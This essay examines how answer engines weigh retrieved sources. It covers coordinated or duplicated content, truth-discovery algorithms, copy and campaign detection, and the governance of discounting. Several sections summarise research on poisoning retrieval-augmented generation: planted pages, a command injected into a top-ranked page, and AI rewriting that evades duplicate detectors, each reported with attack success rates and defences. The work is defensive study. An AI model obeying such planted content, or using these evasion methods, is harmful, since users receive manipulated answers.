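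Suppose a privacy group publishes 3,000 accurate articles on its own website, each describing what a different program does with its users' data. The group names its funders on the site and says it hopes AI systems will use the articles. There is nothing wrong with that hope, since publishers generally want people to find what they publish. Someone who asks an AI about an obscure program may get a good answer for the first time.

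If the same number of articles were all about one antivirus program, each one after the first few would add almost nothing for readers and would mainly take up another place in the search results. Google would probably call this scaled content abuse. The number of articles is therefore a poor test, and a better one is whether each article answers a question that the others don't.

Scale also makes accuracy harder. If 1% of the articles contain a serious error, 30 programs get a false description, and nobody outside the group can edit the site to fix it. The group could make up for some of this by inviting software makers to reply and by publishing its corrections. If it spread the articles over 50 seemingly unconnected websites, it would misrepresent the sites as independent, even if every article were accurate.

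### Crowding out other views

The strongest objection to such a project is that it can distort answers even if the group does everything honestly, because each page an engine uses may keep another out.

Suppose 20 good pages deal with which antivirus program to buy. Four are about privacy, and the other 16 are about detection, speed or price. If an engine picks five of the 20 at random, on average one will be about privacy. If the group adds n privacy pages that are just as good, the average becomes:

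5 × (4 + n)/(20 + n)

| Privacy pages added | Average number about privacy | Average number about anything else |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 4.3 | 0.7 |

Adding 100 pages will worsen the answer for a buyer who cares mainly about catching viruses, even though every page is true and signed. Disclosure doesn't solve the problem, because the buyer can't tell from the group's name on a page which other pages it displaced.

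A hundred unconnected bloggers who all wrote about privacy would have the same effect on the five places. But their interest would be some evidence that buyers care about privacy, while a hundred pages from one group are evidence only that the group cares about it.

The danger is probably smaller than the model implies, since engines don't choose pages at random. The earlier evidence on answer engines also suggests that volume alone often achieves little, and in the Spanish experiment extra text had no effect on articles that were already well developed. Crowding out is therefore likely to be weaker on a busy topic such as antivirus software. A thin topic has fewer pages to crowd out, but it also has no other publishers to balance a one-sided one. None of this research measured how often accurate pages displace other accurate pages.

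### All publishing selects

A defender of the privacy group can reply that every publisher chooses what to cover, including newspapers and even projects to improve an encyclopedia. Thompson and Hanley took their chemistry topics from textbooks and courses at universities such as Harvard and Cambridge. Their articles influenced researchers in the richest countries most and had no clear effect in the poorest. Thompson and Hanley list the choice of topics as one possible reason.

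The web was already unbalanced before the privacy group arrived. In 2017, Spanish Wikipedia's article on the city of Murcia was at least five times as long as the article in any other language, so what a German tourist could easily learn about the city depended on who had written about it. If the privacy group publishes nothing, AI answers will draw more on software makers' marketing. And if the group had to cover speed and price as thoroughly as privacy, it might not be able to publish anything.

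This reply shows that choosing a topic is not wrong in itself, but it doesn't excuse every choice of evidence within that topic. Suppose ten independent audits have examined how one program handles data, and seven found no problem. The group may ignore the program's scanning speed, because it doesn't claim to judge speed. But if it writes only about the three bad audits, it misleads people about data handling, which it does claim to judge. Publishing thirty articles about those three audits misleads people more, even if every article is accurate.

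Some people who disagree may not be able to publish a response, even if the defender says anyone can. A large software company can, but a developer working alone may not have the time, and some views have no organization behind them. At $100 each, 3,000 articles would cost $300,000. Language models have made writing much cheaper, which helps small groups but also lets companies with something to sell publish far more. If everyone responds by publishing more, engines have more pages to choose from, but users may learn nothing new.

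The comparison with newspapers is also limited, because someone who buys a campaigning newspaper knows that every article comes from the same publisher, while an answer engine may present five pages from the privacy group as five sources. The group can reduce this risk by naming itself in the text of each article, saying what it did not examine, and linking to good work by people who disagree. It can also combine articles that cover the same ground. If one page would be as useful to readers as thirty articles, and the group keeps the articles separate only to occupy more places in the results, it is seeking more influence than its evidence justifies.

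## Weighing sources and detecting coordination

An answer engine makes a mistake when it counts five pages from one privacy group as five sources. Database researchers studied this mistake before answer engines existed. A system can try to correct it by credibility weighting, which means giving some sources more influence on an answer than others, or by looking for signs that several sources belong to one campaign. Both methods require information that the pages may not contain.

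### Estimating accuracy and truth together

Truth-discovery algorithms estimate which websites are accurate and which claims are true when an engine starts with neither piece of information. They make an initial guess at both, then use the estimated accuracy of the websites to reassess their claims, and use those reassessed claims to update the accuracy estimates.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, explain a method they first published in 2009. Their example has five websites that list where five computer scientists work, and only site 1 is right about all of them:

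| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 | Site 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

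A majority vote among the first three sites gives the right answer for four researchers and a tie for Carey. On those four, site 1 agreed with the majority every time, site 2 three times and site 3 twice, so site 1's answer about Carey deserves the most trust.

Suppose every question has n wrong answers, and a mistaken site is equally likely to give any of them. The vote of a site with accuracy A then has a weight of nA/(1 − A). If n is 10 and three sites with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 50% each give a different answer, their votes weigh 90, 15 and 10. The eight answers that no site gave each have a weight of 1, so the first site's answer is right with a probability of 90/123, or 73%. The algorithm starts by treating all sites as equally accurate and calculates the probability of each claim. It then resets each site's accuracy to the average probability of its claims, and repeats both steps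 until the estimates converge.

When sites agree, their weights multiply. Two sites with 60% accuracy have a weight of 15 each, and their combined weight of 225 exceeds that of one site with 90% accuracy. Multiplying is correct if the sites are independent, but in the example sites 4 and 5 copied from site 3. In a vote among all five sites, the copies make the majority answer wrong for Dewitt, Carey and Halevy.

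### Catching copiers by their mistakes

Accurate sites agree because there is usually only one right answer. There are many wrong answers, so two sites that make the same mistake probably did not make it independently. Dong and colleagues' method uses this difference to detect copying.

Suppose two sites list the prices of ten antivirus programs. Each is 80% accurate, and there are ten equally likely wrong prices for each program. A copier takes 80% of its entries from the other site and finds the rest itself. For any one program, the chances are:

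| | If the sites are independent | If one copies the other | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same correct price | 64% | 76.8% | × 1.2 |
| Same wrong price | 0.4% | 16.1% | × 40 |
| Different prices | 35.6% | 7.1% | × 0.2 |

Suppose the two sites agree on eight prices and differ on two, and copying seemed as likely as not before we compared their prices. If all eight shared prices are correct, the odds of copying are 1.2⁸ × 0.2², or a probability of about 15%. If two of the eight are wrong, the probability is over 99%. The sites agree equally often in both cases, so a simple measure of similarity would not distinguish the two cases.

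The algorithm keeps a probable copier, since the site may have checked some entries or added its own, but counts only the share of its vote that is likely to be independent, here about a fifth. It also has to look for copying starting in the first round. Otherwise a much-copied site can win the early votes, and the algorithm will then mistake its errors for truths that any accurate site would share.

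Dong and colleagues tested the method on 877 online bookstores that listed authors for 1,263 books, often wrongly. They checked the author lists for 100 of the books against the covers. Majority voting got 71% of the lists right, weighting by accuracy 79%, allowing for copying 83%, and doing both 87%. Popularity was a poor guide to accuracy. A vote among only the ten bookstores that others seemed to copy most got 58% right.

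The method is less reliable when the mistakes are less random. If one wrong price is especially likely, such as last year's, independent sites will often share it, and a shared error then multiplies the odds of copying by about 4 instead of 40. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that the method also fails when sites copy from a good source, because there are few errors to share. It also notes that several sites may copy from a common source or through a chain of other sites.

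Promotional campaigns pose a harder problem. A computer can compare a bookstore's hundreds of claims with those of other stores, but an account opened to publish one antivirus review has no such record. People also can't check "This program is the best" the way they can check a bookstore's entry against the book's cover.

### Voting among retrieved pages

Answer engines mostly read prose, so they can't simply count matching entries. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, found a way to hold a vote anyway. Their system, RobustRAG, works in four steps:

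1. Divide the retrieved pages into small groups.
2. Have the language model answer the question from each group separately, so that a planted page can affect only its own group's answer.
3. Extract the keywords from each answer and count each keyword no more than once per answer.
4. Have the model write the final answer from the most frequent keywords, without seeing the pages again.

If one page says the highest mountain is Mount Fuji and the rest say Everest, "Fuji" gets too few votes to reach the last step, however persuasive the page is. On a set of questions about recent news, the researchers proved that 38% of the answers would be right whatever an attacker wrote, as long as the attacker controlled only a small, fixed number of pages. Most of their tests allowed the attacker one page in ten. Known attacks succeeded about 10% of the time, down from over 90%.

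The defence depends on useful honest pages outnumbering planted ones. Xiang and colleagues accept this limit, and note that beyond it even a person could not answer correctly from the pages alone. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, measured what happens as the attacker's share grows. They gave a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, general-knowledge questions and counted how often it gave the attacker's false answer:

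| Share of pages that are planted | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73% | 27% | 9% |
| 40% | 93% | 46% | 1% |
| 60% | 97% | 63% | 1% |
| 80% | 98% | 75% | 1% |
| 100% | 98% | 83% | 2% |

With RobustRAG, an attacker who controls most of the pages usually wins the vote. This happens in data voids, and a promoter of a little-known product can bring it about by publishing a few pages. Giving one vote to each publisher instead of each page would help, but only if the engine can detect when pages share a publisher.

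TrustRAG's last figure is possible because the system draws on the model's training as well as the retrieved pages. It first sorts the pages into two clusters by meaning and removes a cluster whose pages are suspiciously alike, assuming that an attacker's pages resemble each other more than honest pages do. It then has the model write down relevant information from its training, compare this with the remaining pages, and choose the more reliable answer. When every page is planted, no vote among them can produce a true answer, so a correct one has to come from the model's training. Llama could answer 70% of these questions without any pages.

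That makes TrustRAG a good defence for familiar facts and a poor one for new products. *CamoDocs* (2026) tested it on questions about a fictional world, which no model could have learned about in training. Although nobody had planted any documents, TrustRAG removed 91% of those retrieved, and accuracy fell from 29% to 6%. The clustering step could also hurt honest campaigns. If ten hospitals openly repeat a health agency's warning, their pages will be very similar, and an engine should count them as roughly one source rather than discard them all.

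### Newer defences and what they assume

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses contradictions instead of keywords. The model answers the question from each page separately, and a second model checks which answers contradict each other. The system keeps the largest set of pages whose answers are all consistent. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked pages. In the paper's example, pages 1, 2 and 3 are consistent, and so are pages 1, 2 and 5. The system keeps pages 1, 2 and 3 because page 3 ranks above page 5.

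In a test with GPT-4o-mini and ten pages, a command that the researchers planted in the top-ranked page cut accuracy on news questions from 77% to 49%. With ReliabilityRAG, accuracy fell only from 76% to 70%, and a command in the tenth page had no effect. ReliabilityRAG also wrote much better biographies than RobustRAG, which loses a lot of detail by reducing answers to keywords.

Shen and colleagues' main proof assumes that an attacker controls at most a fifth of the pages. They argue that this is realistic because search engines have had decades of practice against spam. But their method also assumes that planted pages contradict honest ones, which is doubtful for recommendations. A page that praises one antivirus program doesn't contradict a page that praises another, so a planted review could stay in the set of consistent pages that the method keeps. If the checking model treated different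 recommendations as contradictions, honest reviews would contradict each other too, and the system would drop those in the minority.

*ShieldRAG* (2026) adds a second search. It collects a candidate answer from each page, rewrites the question around each candidate, and looks for further evidence before answering. A question about an electric car might produce three candidates, and the system would search for evidence on each. The second search should help if the first missed better pages, but in a data void it may find only more pages by the same promoter.

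Other researchers try to stop planted pages at the retrieval stage. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) concedes that its defences may fail if a false page is as relevant to the question as a true one. For example, a page that says Mount Everest is in Spain is as relevant to a question about its location as a page that says it is in Nepal. Most of the commercial content in this debate is also relevant to the questions it targets, because making it relevant is a GEO firm's main job.

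### Weighting by reputation

An engine could give more weight to sources with a good record instead of giving every page an equal vote. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) replaces the majority vote with a weighted one, which does better as long as the reliability estimates are good. Estimating reliability usually takes a lot of manual fact-checking, so the paper proposes to automate the estimates. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a simpler method, multiplying each page's relevance by a score for the kind of source it comes from.

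Reputation scores make planting harder, but like TrustRank, they favour established sites over new ones. They are also of little use on platforms where anyone can write. On Reddit, for example, accuracy varies from post to post, but a planted post gets the same score as the honest posts around it.

A fixed score for a whole website is also a poor way to handle a conflict of interest. An antivirus maker is an excellent source for its program's price but a bad one for whether the program is the best. *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) assumes that a source with a stake in the answer is not necessarily false or malicious. Its system decides for each pair of question and page whether to let the page through, add context, exclude it or send it for review, rather than labeling publishers permanently. The page on which the SEO firm ranked itself first would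 presumably get added context, so that readers of the answer would know whose ranking it is. The researchers have not yet tested how this changes the answers a model writes.

### What models do without help

A language model that receives conflicting pages weighs them even if nobody has told it how. In an early experiment, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) paired disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with conflicting web pages. Relevance mattered far more than style. Adding an opening sentence that said the text was about the question made a page substantially more convincing, while adding scientific references made little difference or made the page slightly less convincing.

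That experiment left out who had written the pages. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables about fictional people, products and places. The tables in a pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and were attributed to different invented sources. Overall, the models preferred governments to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers.

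Repetition alone reversed these preferences. The researchers set a government table against a social media user's table. Showing the user's table twice instead of once moved the models towards the user's version by 30 percentage points on average. Two identical tables from two different users moved them by 34 points, but a single table with both users' names above it moved them by only 6. The models were therefore responding mainly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people behind it, which is almost the opposite of what Goldman's argument about followers recommends.

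Telling the models that repetition should not influence them reduced the effect but often did not remove it. Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a small model to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, and combined this with an instruction to consider the sources. In one comparison, the combination removed 79% of the repetition effect and kept 73% of the model's original preference between sources.

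Models can also act on information they have rated as not credible. *Beyond Belief* (2026) showed five models false notices, had them rate how credible each notice was, and then let them act on it. After rating a notice three or below on a seven-point scale, the models still took the harmful action in 27% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. Four of the five took harmful actions more often when they weren't asked for a rating. An engine that asks its model to score each source may therefore get sensible scores and still write an answer that ignores them.

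Evidence that only looks rigorous can persuade models too. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), six models compared four sources, one of which disagreed with the rest. When that source described its method and gave statistics, the models moved most of the way towards its estimate, almost as readily when the statistics were impossible. An antivirus reviewer who really timed a scan could therefore lose out to a competitor who invents a more precise figure.

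The name attached to a page can also outweigh its content. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that models' preferences for particular sources sometimes completely overrode what the sources said, and that simple instructions often failed to correct this. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), a claim about where a message came from changes how much weight a model gives the message, even if nothing confirms the claim. A planted page may gain influence just by saying that it summarizes official guidance.

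### Counting copies once

The most direct test of whether models mistake copies for confirmation comes from Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*. They made up 80 false claims about invented people and presented each one in news reports from invented outlets. Four models had to say whether the claims were true. The table gives the share they accepted:

| | One report | Three identical copies | Three different wordings | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
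|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation, and the note made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four, followed the note completely. But three differently worded reports persuaded it every time, and it still accepted 36% of the claims when a note identified the reports as rewrites of one story. A model of this kind can discount copies if it is told they are copies, so the difficult part is identifying them.

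*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) shows that telling every model to count each source once can make answers worse. In the paper's test, two sources each send three reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, and each report is right 65% of the time. The researchers varied the correlation between errors in reports from the same source. If the errors are unrelated, three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports. They are worth 1.7 at a correlation of 0.3, about 1.3 at 0.6, and 1 if they are pure copies.

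Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction exactly in all 744 cases with unrelated errors, which moved their answers further from the correct probability. The instruction also made the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the errors were unrelated, but improved them when the reports were copies. So an engine needs to determine how dependent its sources are, not just whether they are connected.

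Shao and colleagues also cite an older formula that is useful here. For measurements with normally distributed errors, k sources whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose fifty reviewers measure an antivirus program's scan time, and the correlation is 0.5 because they all use similar laptops. Their fifty measurements are worth about 1.96 independent ones. Five such reviewers are already worth 1.67, and no number of them would ever be worth more than 2. An engine that retrieves the first five loses very little by ignoring the rest.

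### Finding copied text

Shared text is the easiest sign that two pages are connected. Near-duplicate detectors usually break each text into short overlapping sequences of words and divide the number of sequences both texts contain by the number that appear in either. If two articles have 100 sequences each and share 75, their similarity is 75/125, or 0.6.

Metales and colleagues used that value as their threshold in a sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. Of 150 matched pairs that they examined more closely, 52 were news-agency stories, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, 22 were syndicated and 8 reproduced a press release. Another 27 were false matches between different articles that shared standard text, such as a login notice. None of these categories is deceptive in itself, so an engine can use a copy detector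 to identify pages that aren't independent, but not to establish that anyone is running a campaign.

AI rewriting defeats this kind of detector. The researchers took 200 articles and edited them as a newspaper might, by removing the agency's name, the first line and the last 30%. The detector still matched 92% of these to the originals. Then they had three language models rewrite the same articles in new words, keeping all the facts. The detector matched none of the 600 rewrites.

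Facts are harder to disguise than wording. The researchers therefore tried a test that counts how many of the people, places and organizations in a report don't appear in an earlier, similar one. Reporters who cover an event separately tend to name different people, whereas a rewrite names the same ones. Given one AI rewrite and one independent report, the test would pick out the rewrite at least 98% of the time. But it detected only 17% of real articles that journalists had based on a common source.

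Removing copies before they reach the model did help. In one trial, the researchers inserted claims into 15,084 real articles. Without a filter, phi4 accepted 57–67% of the false claims. With a filter that passed on only one report from each group of copies, it accepted 9% of the false claims spread by plain copies, 14% of those spread by rewrites, and 34% of those spread by rewrites with invented details. The filter also reduced acceptance of true claims, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2. The researchers say they have no solution for outlets that agree on a false claim and then each write their own story.

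### Accounts that act together

The behaviour of a campaign's accounts may reveal coordination even if their text no longer does. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that links two accounts in a network if they share an unusual trait. The trait can be a reused identity or the same images, series of hashtags, reposts or timing. Tight groups in the network are likely to be coordinated. The method found such groups on Twitter in debates about US elections, the Hong Kong protests and the Syrian civil war, and in attempts to manipulate cryptocurrency prices.

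This method does not need examples of past campaigns, but somebody has to decide which traits are unusual and whether a group is deceptive. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, which described coordination as a spectrum, also tested whether a computer could judge if a group is deceptive. Vargas, Emami and Traynor trained a classifier on campaigns that Twitter had exposed and on ordinary groups. Its inputs were how the accounts in a group reposted each other and whether they posted the same text, link, hashtag, mention or repost within a minute of each other.

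About 98% of the classifier's flags were correct when it had been trained on earlier activity from the same campaigns. On new campaigns and groups, it caught 88% of the campaign activity in the best overall setting, but 60% of its flags were correct. Campaigns made up a quarter of the groups in that setting. When they made up a tenth, and the classifier had fewer campaigns to learn from, 28% of its flags were correct.

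Some of the false alarms involved politicians. Members of the US Congress looked like a disinformation campaign around the 2019 State of the Union address and again when the president declared a national emergency, as did members of the British Parliament on Remembrance Sunday. Each time, the politicians were reacting to the same event, and many politicians have staff who schedule their posts. The same would probably happen to patients responding to a drug recall, or to customers who all complain on the day an antivirus update breaks their computers. An engine that discounted those complaints would lose them when they were most useful.

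### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good detector makes many false accusations if deceptive campaigns are rare. Suppose an engine groups related pages into 10,000 clusters, and 1% of the clusters are deceptive campaigns. Its detector catches 90% of the campaigns and wrongly flags 5% of everything else:

- Of the 100 campaigns, it flags 90.
- Of the 9,900 other clusters, it flags 495.

Only 90 of the 585 flags are correct, or about 15%. In general, if p is the share of clusters that are campaigns, r the share of campaigns that the detector catches, and f the share of other clusters that it wrongly flags, the proportion of correct flags is:

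pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Catching more campaigns would barely make the detector's flags more reliable, but reducing false alarms would help much more. If the detector caught all 100 campaigns and still wrongly flagged 5% of other clusters, only 17% of its flags would be correct. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of them instead, about 90% would be correct.

The detector's accuracy also depends on how common campaigns are in the searches where the engine uses it. If a tenth of the clusters were campaigns, about two thirds of the original detector's flags would be correct, and if half were, 95% would be. It might therefore work fairly well on searches for obscure supplements, where sellers have a strong motive to plant posts, and badly on searches for bus timetables. Nobody has good figures for how common campaigns are in either kind of search, so an operator who set different rules for them would be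 partly guessing.

Another remedy is to require two signals, such as similar text and synchronized posting. If each signal has the error rates above and their errors are unrelated, both would flag 81 of the 100 campaigns and about 25 of the 9,900 other clusters, so 77% of the joint flags would be correct. But the errors often have the same cause. For example, politicians who react to a speech repost each other and use the same hashtags on the same evening. If the second signal is wrong whenever the first one is, it adds no information. Counting overlapping signals as separate evidence is therefore the same mistake as counting copies as separate sources.

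### What outsiders cannot see

A company that runs an answer engine on someone else's search index sees only a few pages per question, which gives it little evidence for detecting a campaign. In the news study, the sample contained about 28% of the articles in the full collection, so if an article had a single copy elsewhere, that copy had only about a 28% chance of being in the sample too. An engine that compares ten retrieved pages will miss far more copies.

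The operator of a large index can compare a page with everything else it has crawled. It also knows how the sites link to each other and roughly when each version first appeared, which helps to show who copied whom. If it runs an advertising business or a dashboard for site owners, as Google does, it may be able to tell that the ad revenue from fifty seemingly unrelated sites goes to one account, or that the sites have the same administrator. A shared account or administrator is much stronger evidence of common ownership than similar prose, and rewriting the articles doesn't hide it.

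Social networks and forums can see which accounts log in from the same device or address, which were created in the same hour, and what users posted and then deleted. Researchers who rely on public data often lack this information. Even the links in public data can be a problem. Vargas and his colleagues found that many links in Twitter's archives were shortened, and some of the websites behind them no longer existed.

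None of these companies can see all of a campaign that uses several platforms. A forum may notice that ten accounts share a device but not that their posts repeat an article on a fake review site, while the search company may notice the repeated text but not the shared device. Both can miss payments, since three real bloggers who take money from one antivirus maker and write their own reviews on their own computers may leave no technical trace.

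The problem would be easier if claims carried a record of where they came from. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) describes such a system for groups of AI agents, based on how Islamic scholars judge a report by the chain of people who passed it on. A second report strengthens a claim only if its chain is separate from the first report's chain. The system refused to count a report as support in all eight test cases where it should have refused, including one where both chains went back to the same source. But it had a record of each chain to examine, which an engine doesn't have when it retrieves an anonymous antivirus review from the open web.

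## Should labs or models discount coordinated content?

An engine that retrieves five glowing reviews of one antivirus program often can't determine whether the program's maker wrote them all, but its answer will still give them some weight. Whether it counts them as five opinions or as one, it makes an assumption about their independence, so counting all five in full isn't a neutral default.

The argument for discounting has four premises:

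1. Users rely on the engine to weigh evidence for them.
2. Sources that hide a common origin seem to offer more support than they do.
3. The engine can detect hidden common origins with tolerable error.
4. Discounting the sources it detects does less harm than leaving them at full weight.

If all four are true, engines should discount such sources. Critics have an objection to each.

### How much error is tolerable

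Suppose q is the chance that a flagged group of pages really is a deceptive campaign. A response to the flag prevents harm h if the group is deceptive, and does harm c if it is honest. The response does more good than harm if:

q·h > (1 − q)·c, or q > c/(c + h)

As an illustration, suppose a deceptive campaign would do 100 units of harm if its pages got full weight. Counting the pages as one source might prevent 70 of those units, since the campaign would still have the influence of one source. If the pages are honest and partly independent, counting them as one might do 5 units of harm. Excluding the pages would prevent all 100 units, but might do 60 units of harm if they were honest, because users would lose them completely.

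With these numbers, counting the pages once is worthwhile if at least 7% of flags are correct. Excluding them is better than doing nothing only if more than 38% are correct, and better than counting them once only if more than 65% are. When the detector in the earlier example flagged pages, it was right about 15% of the time. At that rate, counting the flagged pages once would do about 6 units of good per flag on average, and excluding them would do 36 units of harm.

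The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that how much error is tolerable depends on what the engine does with flagged content. Detectors that are too unreliable to justify removing pages may still be reliable enough to justify counting copies as a single source. An engine could also reasonably act on weaker evidence of coordination when the content recommends an untested peptide than when it recommends a bicycle, because a planted recommendation for the peptide does more harm.

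### Leaving the judgement to users

Some people don't think users want the engine to weigh evidence. They think it should find sources, show who published them, and let users decide whom to believe. People differ in whom they trust, and a company that decides which campaigns count has a lot of power over public debate.

Wen and colleagues discuss a version of this view in a 2026 position paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference. On this view, if an answer cites its sources, users can challenge it much as they would ordinary search results, and existing transparency standards are enough. Wen and colleagues reply that users can open the cited pages but can't see the other candidates, so they can't ask why some sources dominated the answer. This seems right, because when an engine writes one paragraph from five pages out of hundreds, adding links doesn't let users weigh the sources themselves.

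Wen and colleagues want companies and regulators to govern AI answers as well as the pages they draw on. A "Why this answer" panel would trace claims to passages, and users could switch to evidence from a separately assembled set of sources. An answer would carry a label if its evidence had a significant commercial connection. Outside auditors would send the same questions to several engines every day for two weeks, with weekly follow-ups, and record which sources and products appeared. The researchers estimate such an audit would cost $50 to $300.

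To avoid false accusations, Wen and colleagues would show the labels only on clear evidence, such as affiliate links or the "sponsored" tag in a link's code. But that evidence comes mostly from honest publishers. A reviewer who tags a paid link would get a label, while a maker who invented fifty customers would not, and users might then trust the invented customers more. The labels could therefore worsen a problem the researchers warn about, which is that companies that hide their promotion can already outperform those that advertise openly.

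They therefore also want platforms to downrank or exclude sources that use undisclosed influence, as search engines do with link spam. To do that, platforms have to detect the influence. Better defences in the retrieval system would help, but as Wen and colleagues point out, those defences mainly target false or malicious text, and a lot of commercial promotion is accurate.

Users can still do some of the discounting themselves. An engine could group ten linked pages into one entry that users can expand, or ignore paid reviews when a user asks it to. These options mainly help people who already suspect a problem.

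### Grassroots movements and small publishers

Detecting coordinated content is hardest to defend when honest people organize. Suppose a legislature is considering a law on what antivirus programs may do with users' files. A consumer group gives its members a template letter, and 2,000 of them post it under their own names. The software industry hires an agency, which writes a different article for each of 40 companies. A detector that looks for copied text will flag the consumers' letters and miss the industry's articles. It favours the industry, though nobody designed it to, because the industry paid for each article to be different. AI rewriting lets anyone vary a text cheaply, but people who see no reason to hide a template won't bother.

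A detector can also learn a political bias from its training data. If most of the known campaigns in that data supported one side, the detector may treat that side's vocabulary as a sign of coordination.

Defenders of discounting can reply that the engine should look for hidden coordination, which would not include a letter that names the group behind it. They can also test for bias by building pairs of campaigns that differ only in the side they support and comparing how often the detector wrongly flags each. Unequal rates of false alarms would be evidence of bias, but a difference in total flags would not be enough, because one side may run more hidden campaigns. Critics who see only the totals will probably still suspect bias.

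False alarms can especially hurt small publishers, because they may depend on one search engine for most of their readers. In the *Proposed Fair Ranking CR roundtable summary* from the CMA, Britain's competition authority, participants said they had been unable to complain effectively to Google after major ranking updates.

But doing nothing can hurt small publishers too. Google's *Site Reputation Abuse Policy* (2026), a submission to the same authority, gives the example of HouseFresh, a product review site. HouseFresh lost much of its traffic in late 2023, when pages that borrowed the reputation of bigger sites consistently outranked it, and Google says the site recovered once enforcement began. The title of the LinkedIn post that Google cites connects the collapse with "HCU", the usual abbreviation for Google's own "helpful content" update, so enforcement may explain only part of the recovery.

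### Framing a rival

If an engine penalized every product that fake reviews praised, companies could hurt their rivals by buying fake praise for them, just as they could by buying bad links to their rivals' sites. The engine can avoid this by ignoring the fake reviews without penalizing the product.

Copying is a harder case. Someone could copy a rival's genuine reviews onto many junk sites so that the detector groups the originals with the copies. If the engine excluded the whole group, it would lose the genuine reviews. If it instead counted each review once, however many copies existed, the rival would keep the support it deserved and the attack would achieve little.

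Even then, it matters which copy the engine keeps. Participants at the British roundtable complained that people had cloned their sites and that Google had promoted the clones. If an engine kept the clone, users would still have the evidence, but the original publisher would lose the citation and the visitors.

### Companies with a stake in the answer

Suppose a hundred customers of an AI company organize to complain that its assistant leaked their files. When someone asks the assistant whether it is safe, the company's own system has to judge whether the complaints are independent. A search company would have a similar conflict of interest if it had to decide whether one of its large advertisers was behind a network of review sites.

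The European Commission found in its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) that Google Search ranked Google's own services, including those for comparing products and finding flights, more favourably. A company that judges complaints about itself has a similar incentive to favour itself, although the case wasn't about detecting coordinated campaigns.

A company could reduce its conflict of interest by applying one automatic rule to everyone and letting outsiders test it. For content about itself, it could also use only the mildest responses, such as counting copies once and telling the user that the complaints appear to be organized, and never exclude the content. Wikipedia similarly asks editors with a conflict of interest to propose changes and let others decide.

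Secrecy makes all of these problems worse. If a company published nothing about how its detector worked, a publisher it had wrongly flagged could not show where the mistake lay, and nobody could tell whether the detector was biased. But if it published every signal the detector used, campaigners would know what to avoid. A company can partly solve this problem by publishing its rules but not its signals. For example, it could announce that it counts sites with the same owner as one source, without explaining how it identifies the owner. It could then notify the publishers it acts against and let them appeal.

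### Four responses and three deciders

An engine can respond to linked sources in four main ways: tell the user about the link, count the sources once, lower their weight, or exclude them. The decision could fall to the operator of the search index, to the lab that builds the answer engine, or to the model as it writes the answer. Google is both an index operator and a lab, but other labs may search through someone else's index. Each pairing risks a different error:

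| | Index operator | Lab | Model at answer time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the user | The warning gets lost before the answer is written | Standard warnings appear so often that users ignore them | The answer accuses an honest publisher because of its style |
| Count linked sources once | Sites with one owner but separate testing become one source | Copies slip through because the lab can't see who owns the sites | Rewritten copies count separately, and honest sources that agree get merged |
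| Lower the weight | New and small sites sink on every topic | The lab's own views or interests influence a hidden score | The model expresses doubt but still follows the page |
| Exclude | An honest site disappears from every engine that uses the index | Critics of the lab or its partners disappear from its answers | A source disappears from some answers and not others, and nobody can trace why |

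The index operator can best count linked sources as one, because it can see links between sites, early copies and sometimes common owners. Its mistakes also spread furthest, which is a good reason to choose the response that least harms honest pages. Ideally, it would pass the whole group to the model with a note explaining the connection, instead of silently deleting all but one page. The model could then mention the connection when someone asks which program is best, but not when they ask only what a program costs.

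Lowering a source's weight is the hardest response to check, though it looks like a mild compromise between counting the source once and excluding it. A publisher can notice and complain if it vanishes from the results, but if its pages count for 30% less, the publisher and users may never find out. If a company uses such weights at all, outsiders should be able to test them.

Excluding sources makes sense when there is strong evidence of deception, for example when fifty review sites that claim to be independent turn out to belong to one antivirus maker. A person should be able to review that decision, so a model shouldn't make it alone while writing an answer.

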